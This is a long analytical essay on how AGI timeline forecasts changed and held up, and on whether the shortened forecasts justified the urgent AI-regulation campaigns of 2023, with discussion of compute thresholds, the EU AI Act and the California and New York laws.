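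A short timeline may have affected what people asked for more than when they asked. MIRI and Colbourn, who expected AGI soon, wanted to halt development. IBM's Montgomery, who gave no forecast, didn't want to "slam the brakes on innovation". Three examples can't establish a pattern, and IBM had commercial reasons to prefer light rules.

The combined account could still be wrong, because using GPT-4 may lead someone both to expect AGI sooner and to start campaigning, without the new forecast causing the campaigning. The most useful evidence on this comes from people whose forecasts changed little in 2023 but whose work changed a lot. MIRI is close to such a case. It shows that something other than a new forecast can lead people to take up advocacy, but it doesn't show that they would have done so if they had expected AGI in 2070.

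Forecasts also had an indirect effect through the senior scientists. Hinton spoke out because he had come to expect AI smarter than people much sooner, and MIRI took his statements as a sign that the world was ready to listen. His forecast therefore contributed to the receptiveness that encouraged others, even those whose own forecasts had barely changed, so any fixed split of credit for the campaign between forecasts and receptiveness would be artificial.

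A better test would compare longtermist researchers with long timelines to those with short ones, before and after ChatGPT. If both groups turned to advocacy at the same rate, short timelines were not the motive. Rethink Priorities surveyed people about both their timelines and their policy goals in October and November 2022, finishing around the time of ChatGPT's release. Asking the same people the same questions a year later would come close to this comparison.

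The accounts of people who became advocates are incomplete evidence of what prompted the advocacy, because people who saw the same events and carried on with their research had little reason to explain themselves. Lisa Thiergart was an exception, and recorded her dissent in a footnote to MIRI's strategy. She supported some policy work in the short term, but thought MIRI could contribute more through research. Over the next one to three years, she expected more from influencing laboratories than from regulation.

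## How have the shortened forecasts held up?

The shortened forecasts have held up better than the long ones they replaced. AI has progressed faster since 2020 than most forecasters expected, and many of them now put AGI in the early 2030s. But AGI had not arrived by October 2026, so a few of the earliest predicted dates were too early. Most of the dates are still in the future, so nobody can check them yet.

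### Predictions that have come due

In her 2020 report, Cotra expected a developer to spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025. Two years later, the superforecasters in the Persuasion Tournament expected the most expensive run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million by 2030 and $300 million by 2050. A reader compared these figures in a comment on Yudkowsky's LessWrong post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025). Cotra's spending forecast was roughly right, and the superforecasters' was far too low. The superforecasters' median date for AGI, 2060, is hard to trust because they expected spending to grow by less than 10% a year on average.

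In 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky had given this a 16% chance of happening by then, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had given it 8%, and the superforecasters had given it at least 5%. Even Yudkowsky thought it unlikely, although events with a 16% chance do happen.

Jacob Steinhardt, who ran the 2021 benchmark contest, recalled in the same discussion that the results on competition mathematics had surprised almost everyone, including some AI specialists whose forecasts he had used as a check. The better forecasters adjusted after the first surprise and were mostly well calibrated from then on, meaning that events happened about as often as they predicted.

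Other predictions were too early. Colbourn warned in May 2023 that there might be only months left to act, and more than three years have passed without AGI. That spring, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in January 2026, according to The Decoder. The question was still open after that month, and by July 2026 the median forecast had slipped by two years and seven months, to August 2028.

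In 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. One of them commented on Yudkowsky's post that the scenario was never a confident prediction, though he considered 2027 close to the most likely year. The team calculated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo thinks his 2021 story about the years up to 2026 "held up pretty well".

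In July 2023, Amodei warned the Senate that within two to three years AI could supply the missing steps in making biological weapons. The date for that forecast has also arrived. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both raised their risk ratings for biological weapons. The higher ratings are consistent with the warning, but they are partly precautionary and don't prove that a model can supply every missing step.

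### What biological anchors got right and wrong

Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's method in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, relying on a 2025 report card by John Crox. Crox had used Epoch AI's data to check a successor to Cotra's model, published in early 2023 by Tom Davidson, her colleague at Open Philanthropy. Davidson allowed for AI that speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

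Alexander found that both models were close on two of their main assumptions, how quickly companies would increase their spending and how quickly compute would get cheaper. Both models ignored a smaller factor, that developers now also train for longer. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra had assumed would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200%.

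The difference between these percentages is larger than it looks because they compound. Over a decade, algorithms become about 14 times more efficient at 30% a year and about 59,000 times more efficient at 200% a year.

Cotra's estimate came mainly from one study of image recognition. The study measured how much compute later systems needed to match AlexNet, a well-known system from 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra then lowered this rate because researchers could work directly on a well-defined benchmark but had no transformative model to improve.

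Her adjustment explains about a third of the error, but most of it came from the study itself. Later research found that the measured pace of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and that it is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task, unlike improving the best language models.

Cotra had acknowledged this weakness, writing that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the other three main components of her model.

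### How one parameter moves the date

Forecasters define "effective compute" as the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Alexander says it would have to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion, between 2020 and transformative AI.

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold each year, and it actually grew 10.7-fold. A simple calculation shows what this does to the date:

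| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow a trillionfold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.6 times | 22 | About 2042 |
| The same, with only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 times | 13 | About 2033 |
| Everything corrected | 10.7 times | 12 | About 2032 |

Correcting the algorithms alone brings the date forward by nine years, and correcting everything else adds only about one more. This calculation is much cruder than Cotra's model, which gives later dates because it limits both spending and how far algorithms can improve.

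Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress, which a reader of Yudkowsky's post quoted in full, matter more than Alexander's review suggests. For the medium-horizon anchor, to which she gave the most weight, Cotra allowed a thousandfold improvement by 2100. If efficiency triples every year, it grows 729-fold between 2020 and 2026, nearly exhausting that limit. For the short-horizon anchor she allowed only a hundredfold improvement, which would have run out by 2025. So anyone who corrects the rate also has to raise the limits, or algorithms stop contributing to the forecast just when they have become important. Keeping some limit might still be reasonable, since it is unclear whether efficiency gains in training today's models will carry over to a transformative one.

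When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model predicted AGI in 2030. Alexander was impressed that correcting so few estimates brought it into line with current opinion. But that agreement is weak evidence for the model, because people base their opinions on much of the same data. AGI would have to arrive around 2030 to confirm the model.

### Were the critics right about the method?

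Yudkowsky had rejected biological anchors in 2021. He did not think the amount of computation in brains was a good guide to how much an AI needs, and he expected a new approach to replace deep learning before the 2050s and make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replied that no such replacement has appeared and that scaling has stayed fairly predictable. He saw one important change, around 2024, when developers began having models use more compute to work through a problem before answering, but he did not think it invalidated the method.

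Yudkowsky was nevertheless right that the forecast was too late. He had argued that AGI would come before the 2050s, either because deep learning would succeed early or because researchers would find something better. Alexander thinks the first is happening.

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different objection, that the model mainly restated an assumption that computers will keep getting cheaper. He also mentioned, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image recognition. Alexander considers the main objection mistaken, but algorithmic progress turned out to be the parameter that mattered most.

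In 2022 the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also noticed that she had entered some of the most important quantities, including the pace of algorithmic progress, as single numbers. Entering a range for each would have raised the model's probability of early dates.

Cotra's biological anchors model gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as today's typical median forecast. This is a serious problem for one defence of the method. Karnofsky (2021), in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting rough limits on the date. A reader who treated the early end of the model's range as a limit would have been poorly prepared for the dates that now seem most likely.

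### Where forecasts stand now

| Forecaster | Target | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | January 2026 (spring 2023) | August 2028 (July 2026) |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2031 (spring 2023) | October 2032 (July 2026) |
| Karnofsky | Transformative AI | 50% by 2060 (2021) | Over 50% by about 2031 (December 2025) |
| Davidson's model | AGI | 2043 (2023) | 2030 (Crox's 2025 recalculation) |
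| Redwood Research | AI that fully automates AI research and development | 50% by the start of 2033 (early 2025) | 45% by the start of 2033 (August 2025) |

Since 2023, forecasters with late dates have tended to move earlier and those with early dates have tended to move later, so many medians now fall within a few years of each other, even though the forecasters are predicting different things. The medians also don't show how uncertain forecasters remain. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives Metaculus's February 2026 forecast as a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, which leaves an even chance that it comes later. This appears to be the harder of Metaculus's AGI questions, judging by the date and the number of forecasters.

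The people who pushed back their forecasts in 2025 followed AI closely. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that works directly with AI models, published *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Its author had thought at the start of the year that progress might suddenly speed up, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. By August progress was somewhat faster than before, but without a big jump. The author lowered their estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

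The author relied heavily on tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon had doubled about every 210 days over the long run, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. The author expected growth to slow to a doubling about every 170 days for the next two years.

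The time horizon has grown faster than that. In January 2026 METR put its doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates by other groups were around four months. In May METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and said its tests could not reliably measure anything longer. One of the main reasons given in 2025 for moving forecasts to later dates therefore looks weaker now.

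The tests consist largely of programming and similar tasks with clear success criteria, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace an employee for two days. It also differs from Cotra's "effective horizon length", which concerns training data, though *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the two. A model might learn to do long tasks by training mostly on short ones, so METR's results do not directly show which of her anchors was right.

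Whether Cotra's original date is still plausible depends on what she was forecasting. Alexander treats her forecast as one about AGI and no longer finds a date in the 2050s believable. But she was forecasting economic growth ten times faster than today's. A reader of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* on the Effective Altruism Forum thought about 2050 was still reasonable for that, and gave a personal median of 2045. Factories, power stations and laws could hold back growth for years after AI matched people at intellectual work. This argument is sensible, but it also lets a forecaster defend a late date for a long time without being proved wrong.

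### What hindsight can decide

In 2022 Cotra gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2026 and a 35% chance by 2036. The tenfold acceleration in world economic growth that such AI would bring has not begun, but she gave that outcome a 90% chance, so it is very weak evidence against her forecast. If 2026 ends without transformative AI, her forecast implies that the chance of its arriving by 2036 falls from 35% to 28%.

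This also doesn't show whether her 2022 update was right. Her 2020 model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, which implies at least a 92% chance of none by 2026. The two forecasts are therefore almost the same for the present. Only intermediate evidence, such as spending, algorithmic progress and time horizons, can distinguish them so far, and it mostly favours the earlier date.

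The April 2022 fire-alarm post gave a chance of over 30% that extremely dangerous capabilities were only three to seven years away, meaning between April 2025 and April 2029. More than half of the seven years has passed. But the post didn't specify a test for "extremely dangerous", and people may well disagree about whether AI has already met the description. Even if it clearly hasn't by 2029, a forecast of only a little over 30% will not have been unreasonable.

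Yudkowsky made two predictions with firmer dates, though he was not entirely serious about either. In 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. Shortly after ChatGPT came out, he wrote on Twitter that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten". A reader quoted this under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* and calculated that such a child would start kindergarten in September 2028. The reader interpreted the two statements as a median of 2028 to 2030 and thought the odds were only slightly better than even that Yudkowsky's date would prove closer than Cotra's.

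Yudkowsky objected that he had told Cotra nobody knew the date, and had said her timelines were too long only when she pressed him for a direction. If so, he took less risk of being wrong than she did, because she published a distribution that critics could check, as Crox did, while his answer would look right if AGI came at any time before her median.

### Did Open Philanthropy act on its long forecasts?

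In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky set out to test his belief that Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism had held badly mistaken views before ChatGPT, with a median around 2050 for AGI and a chance of catastrophe below 10%. He claimed that these views had controlled funding and drawn attention away from more accurate ones. Staff had told him in person that MIRI would have to satisfy the outlook represented by Cotra's report to get money. He asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines and greater fears had been able to direct substantial sums.

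Open Philanthropy had publicly accepted a 10% chance by 2036, but he did not think this was a defence. He compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who, while others try to fill the lifeboats, tells everyone the ship has a 10% chance of going down within a week. In his view, a respected funder with a moderate estimate could do more harm than no funder at all.

Rohin Shah, whose Berkeley laboratory had received money from Open Philanthropy, agreed with part of this. He thought a 30-year median and a 10% risk of ruin fairly summarised the organisation's views around 2020. But he doubted that these views had much effect on grants for technical research, because funders and researchers prefer to focus on scenarios where AGI comes soon and they can have more influence. He also remembered an employee refusing to tell him the organisation's view on a question, so that the people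 it funded would not simply adopt it.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, believed that most of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety had been aimed at scenarios with earlier AGI and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that he would have given AI a lower priority if he hadn't thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Shlegeris argued that the organisation would have made very different grants if it had assumed that AI was more than 30 years away. He acknowledged that he had given evidence for only some of these claims.

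Karnofsky, who oversaw the work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, replied that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action". He had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He accepted that his old timelines might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. But he argued that mediocre forecasts can still support good decisions, just as a trader can decide whether to buy a share without working out every price it might reach.

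Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thought a funder who believes disaster is unlikely but wants some research "just in case" tends to get papers that do more harm than good, because researchers learn what the funder wants to hear. Shah also conceded that some communities had deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, though he attributed this more to its reputation than to its money.

Everyone in this exchange had a stake in it. Karnofsky was defending his own record, Shah had worked at an organisation that received grants, and Yudkowsky's institute had wanted more money than it got. The replies make a good case that Open Philanthropy took early AGI seriously when it funded research, but they are weaker on public influence. One participant recalled that in 2018 two people close to the organisation took short timelines seriously but would discuss them only in confidence, because they feared that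 announcing them would attract people to AI without making them worry about the risks. If others did the same, the forecasts published in those years put AGI later than some insiders expected.

A recollection from the Future of Humanity Institute also counts against the idea that long forecasts delayed policy work. In a comment under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, one of its researchers described a 2017 exercise in which eight people, many of them well-known staff, each drew a probability curve for the arrival of AGI without seeing the others'. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079, which puts the middle at 2034. Also in 2017, Flynn advised people to wait. Several of his colleagues at the institute already had medians close to those of forecasts made in 2026, but the consensus he described was still against early advocacy.

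In his reply, Karnofsky recalled that many of the people with the shortest timelines wanted Open Philanthropy to spend more aggressively on alignment research and put less effort into policy. If Open Philanthropy had adopted their forecasts and followed their advice, it would probably have done less to prepare for the legislation that people began to demand in 2023.

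## Did it follow that advocacy could not wait?

A shorter forecast wasn't enough to show that advocates had to start at once. It says nothing about whether a policy is any good, and only partly settles whether a few more years of research would be worth the delay. Written out in full, the argument for acting in 2023 has four premises:

1. AGI may arrive within the time it takes to put a policy in place.
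2. A policy that advocates seek now would do more good than harm.
3. Waiting would not improve the policy enough to make up for the risk of being too late.
4. Asking early does not spoil the chances of a later campaign.

If all four are true, advocates should start now.

Delaying advocacy does harm only if AGI arrives after an early law would have taken effect but before a later one would. So the case for urgency depends on how long it takes to bring a law into force as well as on when AGI will arrive.

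### How long laws have taken

In 2023 people had to guess whether advocacy could wait. Several governments have since adopted rules for advanced AI, and the table shows how long each took, starting from the pause letter of 22 March 2023.

| Rule | What happened | Time since the pause letter |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Issued in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 7 months |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Never took effect |
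| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Applied from August 2025 | 2 years 4 months |
| California's SB 53 | Took effect in January 2026 | 2 years 9 months |
| EU AI Act, fines for providers of those models | Possible from August 2026 | 3 years 4 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 3 years 9 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | Due in December 2027 | 4 years 8 months |

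The European dates come from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), and WXXI News reported the New York date in October 2026.

The European figures make advocacy look faster than it was. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so campaigners in 2023 were trying to change a bill that was already well advanced. The Commission gained the power to fine model providers more than five years after the proposal, and the rules for high-risk uses will take effect more than six and a half years after it. Those rules were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

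The American state laws took less time but require less. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes SB 53 and the RAISE Act as mainly transparency laws. They make developers publish safety policies much like those leading companies already published voluntarily. On this record, a campaign for such a law takes roughly three to four years. No comparable figure exists for licences or a moratorium, because no government in the table has adopted either.

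This weakens the case for hurry. Delay does the least damage to policies that can be achieved quickly (see the earlier section on waiting). The laws that passed were of this kind, so their advocates had the least reason to start early. The case for starting early is strongest for the slow, ambitious measures that nobody has yet obtained.

Besides passing the law, a government also has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design flexible legal powers, which Winter and Bullock point out takes years. If it starts only when the danger is unmistakable, they write, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". The European AI Office, which enforces the model rules, is an example of how preparation lets a regulator act quickly. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first binding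 requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after it gained the power to enforce them.

In May 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed, estimated how soon working AI regulations could be in place. He wrote in "Shift Resources to Advocacy Now", part of his series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, that a bill with massive support in both parties might produce them by October 2027. Since no such support existed, he added three years to build a movement, which put the date around 2030. Many current forecasts put AGI only a few years after that.

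### Which policies did the forecasts support?

None in particular, so the campaigners of 2023 needed separate grounds for each measure they proposed.

The head of the Center for AI Policy based his argument on incentives, so it did not depend on a date for AGI. When a company releases a model too early, its executives get much of the profit and prestige, while other people bear most of the harm. He wanted developers to check with at least one other party, such as an auditor, an insurer, a regulator or an employee with whistleblower protection, before deploying a billion-dollar model. He compared the situation to cars without seat belts, which companies kept selling until somebody made them stop.

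He estimated that his group's proposals would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. He compared this with a rough estimate of the benefit. If a law has a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life is conservatively valued at $1 million, the law is worth $1 trillion.

But this calculation assumes that the law can only help. If it also has a 0.1% chance of causing such a disaster, say by letting a more reckless developer take the lead, the expected benefit disappears. If that chance is 0.2%, the law does $1 trillion of expected net harm. The high stakes make it more important to find out whether the law would lower the risk overall, but they aren't evidence that it would.

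Some critics thought the campaign had misjudged the danger. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control it. On that view, a licensing scheme that left a few companies in control could be worse than none. The head of the Center for AI Policy answered a version of this worry by arguing that a company that can spend a billion dollars on training can spend a million on an audit, so an audit requirement would hardly drive anyone out of the market. That is a fair answer about audits, but a licence that an official can refuse is a much bigger obstacle for a newcomer.

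Reporting rules had the strongest case for adoption, given what people knew in 2023. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule the US Commerce Department proposed to carry out the executive order would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the details, but none of the affected companies objected to the basic idea. The rule would have wasted very little if AI had then stalled, and officials would have known more about AI if it had not. Justifying a moratorium required much stronger beliefs about how dangerous the next models would be.

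### Did the compute thresholds lock governments in?

The compute thresholds of 2023 are a good test of Flynn's fear of path dependence, because they put a number into law while the technology was changing quickly. The American order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", which brings additional duties.

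Both thresholds quickly became outdated. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models above the European threshold in April 2025 and two above the American one. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above the European threshold and 81 above the American one. The European threshold was meant to pick out exceptional models, but on this forecast it will apply to many ordinary ones.

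A threshold based on training compute may also miss some models that matter. By 2025 developers were improving their models' answers by spending more compute on inference, which is running a model after it has been trained. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. With 10,000 times the usual compute at inference, it might perform like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, yet the first model falls below both the European and American thresholds and the second is above both. A model often stops improving after a while unless researchers find better ways to use the extra compute. Still, OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither threshold accounts for inference.

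Companies could also save training compute through model expansion, which means enlarging a smaller model they have already trained instead of starting again. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) assumes this saves 20% to 76% of the compute, and suggests halving the threshold for models made this way.

The harm done by an outdated compute threshold depends on how the threshold is used. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats compute as most useful for initially selecting models for regulators to examine more closely. A threshold that is too low creates extra paperwork for some companies, but one that is too high or measures the wrong thing is worse, because a dangerous model may escape examination altogether.

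President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, and the Commerce Department later abandoned its proposed reporting rule. Because the rule needed no vote in Congress, it could be introduced quickly and dropped just as quickly, which was a problem for people who wanted lasting oversight of AI. Some conservatives had also objected to the order's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, which gives the president special powers over industry.

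The EU had tried to make the threshold easy to revise. *Article 51* of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend it when technical progress makes this necessary, using a "delegated act" rather than a new law. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also favoured a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption that their model is risky.

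The Commission was slow to use this power. In February 2026 it listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had still not committed to a change, as Bertuzzi noted in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). In September, *Beyond Training* still gave the threshold as 10^25. This supports Flynn to some extent, because officials had the legal power to update a number that governments and experts agreed was out of date, and more than a year later they had not done so.

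But the Act was hardly irreversible, since the EU changed other parts of it within two years of its entry into force. Parliament adopted its position on a package of amendments on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026), and the changes took effect on 27 July. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* calls this the Act's first substantive amendment. The package delayed the rules for high-risk uses, banned two more practices and strengthened the AI Office, but left the duties of model providers on schedule.

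California came closer to writing a mistake into law with SB 1047, which would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock argue that this threshold would have been more or less obsolete by January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model that this one was built on. The legislature would have needed a new bill to change the threshold. Earlier drafts had let a regulator define which models were covered. Legislators probably added the fixed threshold as a concession to critics, to reassure small companies that the law would not affect them.

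Judging by the thresholds so far, Flynn seems to have been right about how quickly detailed rules become outdated, but too pessimistic about whether governments can get rid of them. But three years is a short trial. Companies and officials have only begun to build their routines around these laws, which may become harder to undo.

### What would waiting have taught?

Somebody drafting a threshold in 2026 knows, as nobody could have in 2023, that inference matters, that a cheap training run can produce a strong model, and that a number fixed in a statute may be out of date within months. People would have learned some of this without any regulation, since DeepSeek would have trained its model anyway. Delaying SB 1047 by half a year would have exposed a serious defect in the bill.

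Three years after the pause letter, researchers understand much better what is wrong with the thresholds, but drafters still have no replacement that is ready to use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models that developers have trained further to make use of heavy inference. A regulator would then have to find out how a company runs a model after releasing it. *Beyond Training* observes that even the most detailed technical defence of the European threshold leaves open how to enforce inference rules.

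The head of the Center for AI Policy thought this would keep happening. With an ordinary technology, a government that feels overwhelmed can wait a few years for it to settle down. But if AI is speeding up, each new set of advances arrives before anyone has understood the last, and a law will be no easier to draft later. He also thought a law that became useless in 2032 would still have been worth passing if it had prevented an engineered pandemic in 2028.

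His argument is strong against waiting for the technology to settle, but weaker against spending a little longer on a particular clause. His group tried to deal with the problem in its model bill by proposing an office to keep the technical thresholds up to date, but the European threshold shows that such a power helps only if officials use it.

People also learn little by waiting if nobody does the work in the meantime. In 2025 another post in *An Activist View of AI Governance* still listed strict liability, one of Flynn's open questions, among the ideas that nobody had adequately worked out. Legal scholars had written about it by then, but legislators in most states had no text they could adopt. The series estimated that AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, so a shortage of researchers does not explain why the work was unfinished.

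Regulators can learn some things only by having a rule. When the AI Office began using its powers, it wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. More years of research would not have shown which companies would ignore a legal duty. The case for waiting is therefore weaker for measures meant mainly to produce information.

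### Crying wolf

In June 2023 a researcher on the Effective Altruism Forum warned that the campaign might have succeeded too early. The researcher thought AI that could threaten human existence was probably more than ten years away, perhaps more than 20 or 30, although nobody could rule out an earlier date. Newspapers were giving the public a much more urgent impression. If nothing catastrophic had happened by 2028, people might remember 2023 as an embarrassing panic. Political leaders who had risked their reputations by warning of the danger would be reluctant to do so again, possibly just as the danger was becoming real.

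The researcher thought this level of public concern might prove necessary even if AGI was decades away, and did not conclude that people should have kept quiet. In the researcher's view, campaigners should say plainly that nobody knew the date and explain that some choices could not wait. They should also cooperate with people who worried about AI's existing harms, since in five years those people might look like the ones who had been right.

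A reader replied that AI would keep doing impressive things even if it took 30 years to become transformative. People in 2033 would see that more was coming, so they would not think the warnings of 2023 had been foolish. The researcher accepted this as a strong counterargument. Another reader disagreed, arguing that if AI became more useful every year and caused no great disaster, people would grow fond of it and conclude that the pessimists had tried to hold back something wonderful.

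So far events have favoured the first reader. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on his own industry to slow down, which suggests that not everyone regarded the warnings of 2023 as a joke. But 2028 has not arrived, and the second reader worries about a longer period of harmless progress.

How much early failure hurts makes a large difference to whether advocates should take the risk. Suppose that a later campaign for a good law would have a 50% chance of success, but that this falls to c if an early campaign has already failed. Let p be the early campaign's chance of success, and s the chance that the later law would still be in time. The early attempt is worthwhile when

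p + (1 − p) × c × s > 0.5 × s

With the dates used earlier (2030 for the early law and 2036 for the later one), s is about 0.92 under Cotra's 2020 forecast and 0.76 under her 2022 forecast. The table gives the chance of success the early campaign needs.

| Effect of an early failure on the later campaign's chances | Needed on the 2020 forecast | Needed on the 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 50% to 40% | 15% | 11% |
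| Falls from 50% to 20% | 34% | 27% |

A shorter forecast makes an early attempt only a little easier to justify, and the damage from failure matters more. An advocate who expects a failed campaign to make people less willing to consider the subject again should be cautious whether the forecast is short or long, but one who expects it to be mostly forgotten can try even when success is unlikely.

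California's SB 1047 is one example of an early failure. After its veto, some people feared that legislators elsewhere would think the case for AI safety laws was weak because even California had rejected one. A year later the state adopted SB 53, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. The veto didn't prevent later laws, though their sponsors may have asked for less because of it.

Katja Grace thinks people are too afraid of false alarms. On her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, she reasons that if a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, it is worth raising up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. Warnings are often about unlikely events, so most of them should not come true even when the person giving them has judged the odds correctly. She wants people to judge forecasters by their record over many predictions. Her arithmetic holds only if the villagers still respond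 to the hundredth alarm, and the objection from 2023 was that they might not. Tracking forecasters' records partly answers that objection, because it lets people keep trusting someone who gave disasters a 10% chance when most of them didn't happen.

Another writer on AI safety asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had turned out false, and received none that met the test. The pause letter and the statement on extinction gave no date. Hinton's range runs to 2043, but the months that Colbourn gave have long passed. The people who gave no date in 2023, or gave a wide range, did the least to endanger later campaigns.

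### Later versions of the argument

In 2022, Brundage thought timelines were overrated. He gave them far more weight in *Time's Up for AI Policy*, which he wrote in December 2024, on the day OpenAI announced o3. He was almost certain that AI would exceed people in nearly every cognitive domain within a few years. He argued that anyone who could help should do so "now or in the next few months" instead of preparing to have influence later. This reverses the career advice of 2017 and 2021.

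Brundage wanted comprehensive AI regulation in the United States by the end of 2025. When Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026, Congress had still passed no substantial law on frontier AI. Given the lead times in the table, one year was unlikely to be enough. Advocates who set such deadlines should also be ready to say what is still worth doing afterward, since a law passed in 2028 would miss his deadline but could still be useful.

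In April 2025 the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in the development of frontier models, wanted people to talk less about timelines. The leader said some people were giving up good projects that would reach their full effect only in 2029 to look for quicker ones that were usually worse. They planned as if the world would end on their median date for AGI, ignoring both the good a project could do before then and the large chance that AGI would come later. The leader thought a plan that had to change with every new forecast was probably too fragile to be worth pursuing.

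This is good advice about medians, but the case for a pause depends on timelines more than it seems to. The same post justified campaigning by saying that catastrophe had been too likely and too close for at least two years, and "too close" is a loose forecast. Dropping the date also makes the argument depend more on the claim that the policy is good. People already convinced that a pause would help have little use for a new forecast, but telling people to act doesn't help those who are unsure. One reader objected that empirical work on timelines had persuaded people in government to take AGI seriously.

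Winter and Bullock assume only that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years. They conclude that governments should spend almost without limit on their ability to regulate, but avoid heavy regulation for now. They recommend reporting rules, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security at AI companies and much more hiring of experts. They oppose both a moratorium and a licensing system that would allow only models already proven safe. They write that regulation is "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect", and that governments have a poor record of predicting technology. They cite a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

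Winter and Bullock's plan keeps the best of Flynn's advice without requiring advocates to stay silent. Its weakness, which they partly acknowledge, is that somebody must recognise when to stop preparing and start regulating. Like Bengio and his co-authors in 2023, they suggest rules with automatic triggers, but people will disagree about the triggers. Officials with new powers may also look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that a power to collect reports is hard to abuse. Their answer works well for reporting but less well for the broader powers an emergency might require.

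Someone who thinks AGI is distant rejects the argument's first premise, but can still favour action, as Gary Marcus did before the Senate. Lazar and colleagues were concerned about who controls the technology, which is equally pressing whether progress is slow or fast. Such critics may support some of the same laws as the campaigners, but they would object to any measure whose only purpose is to prepare for AGI.

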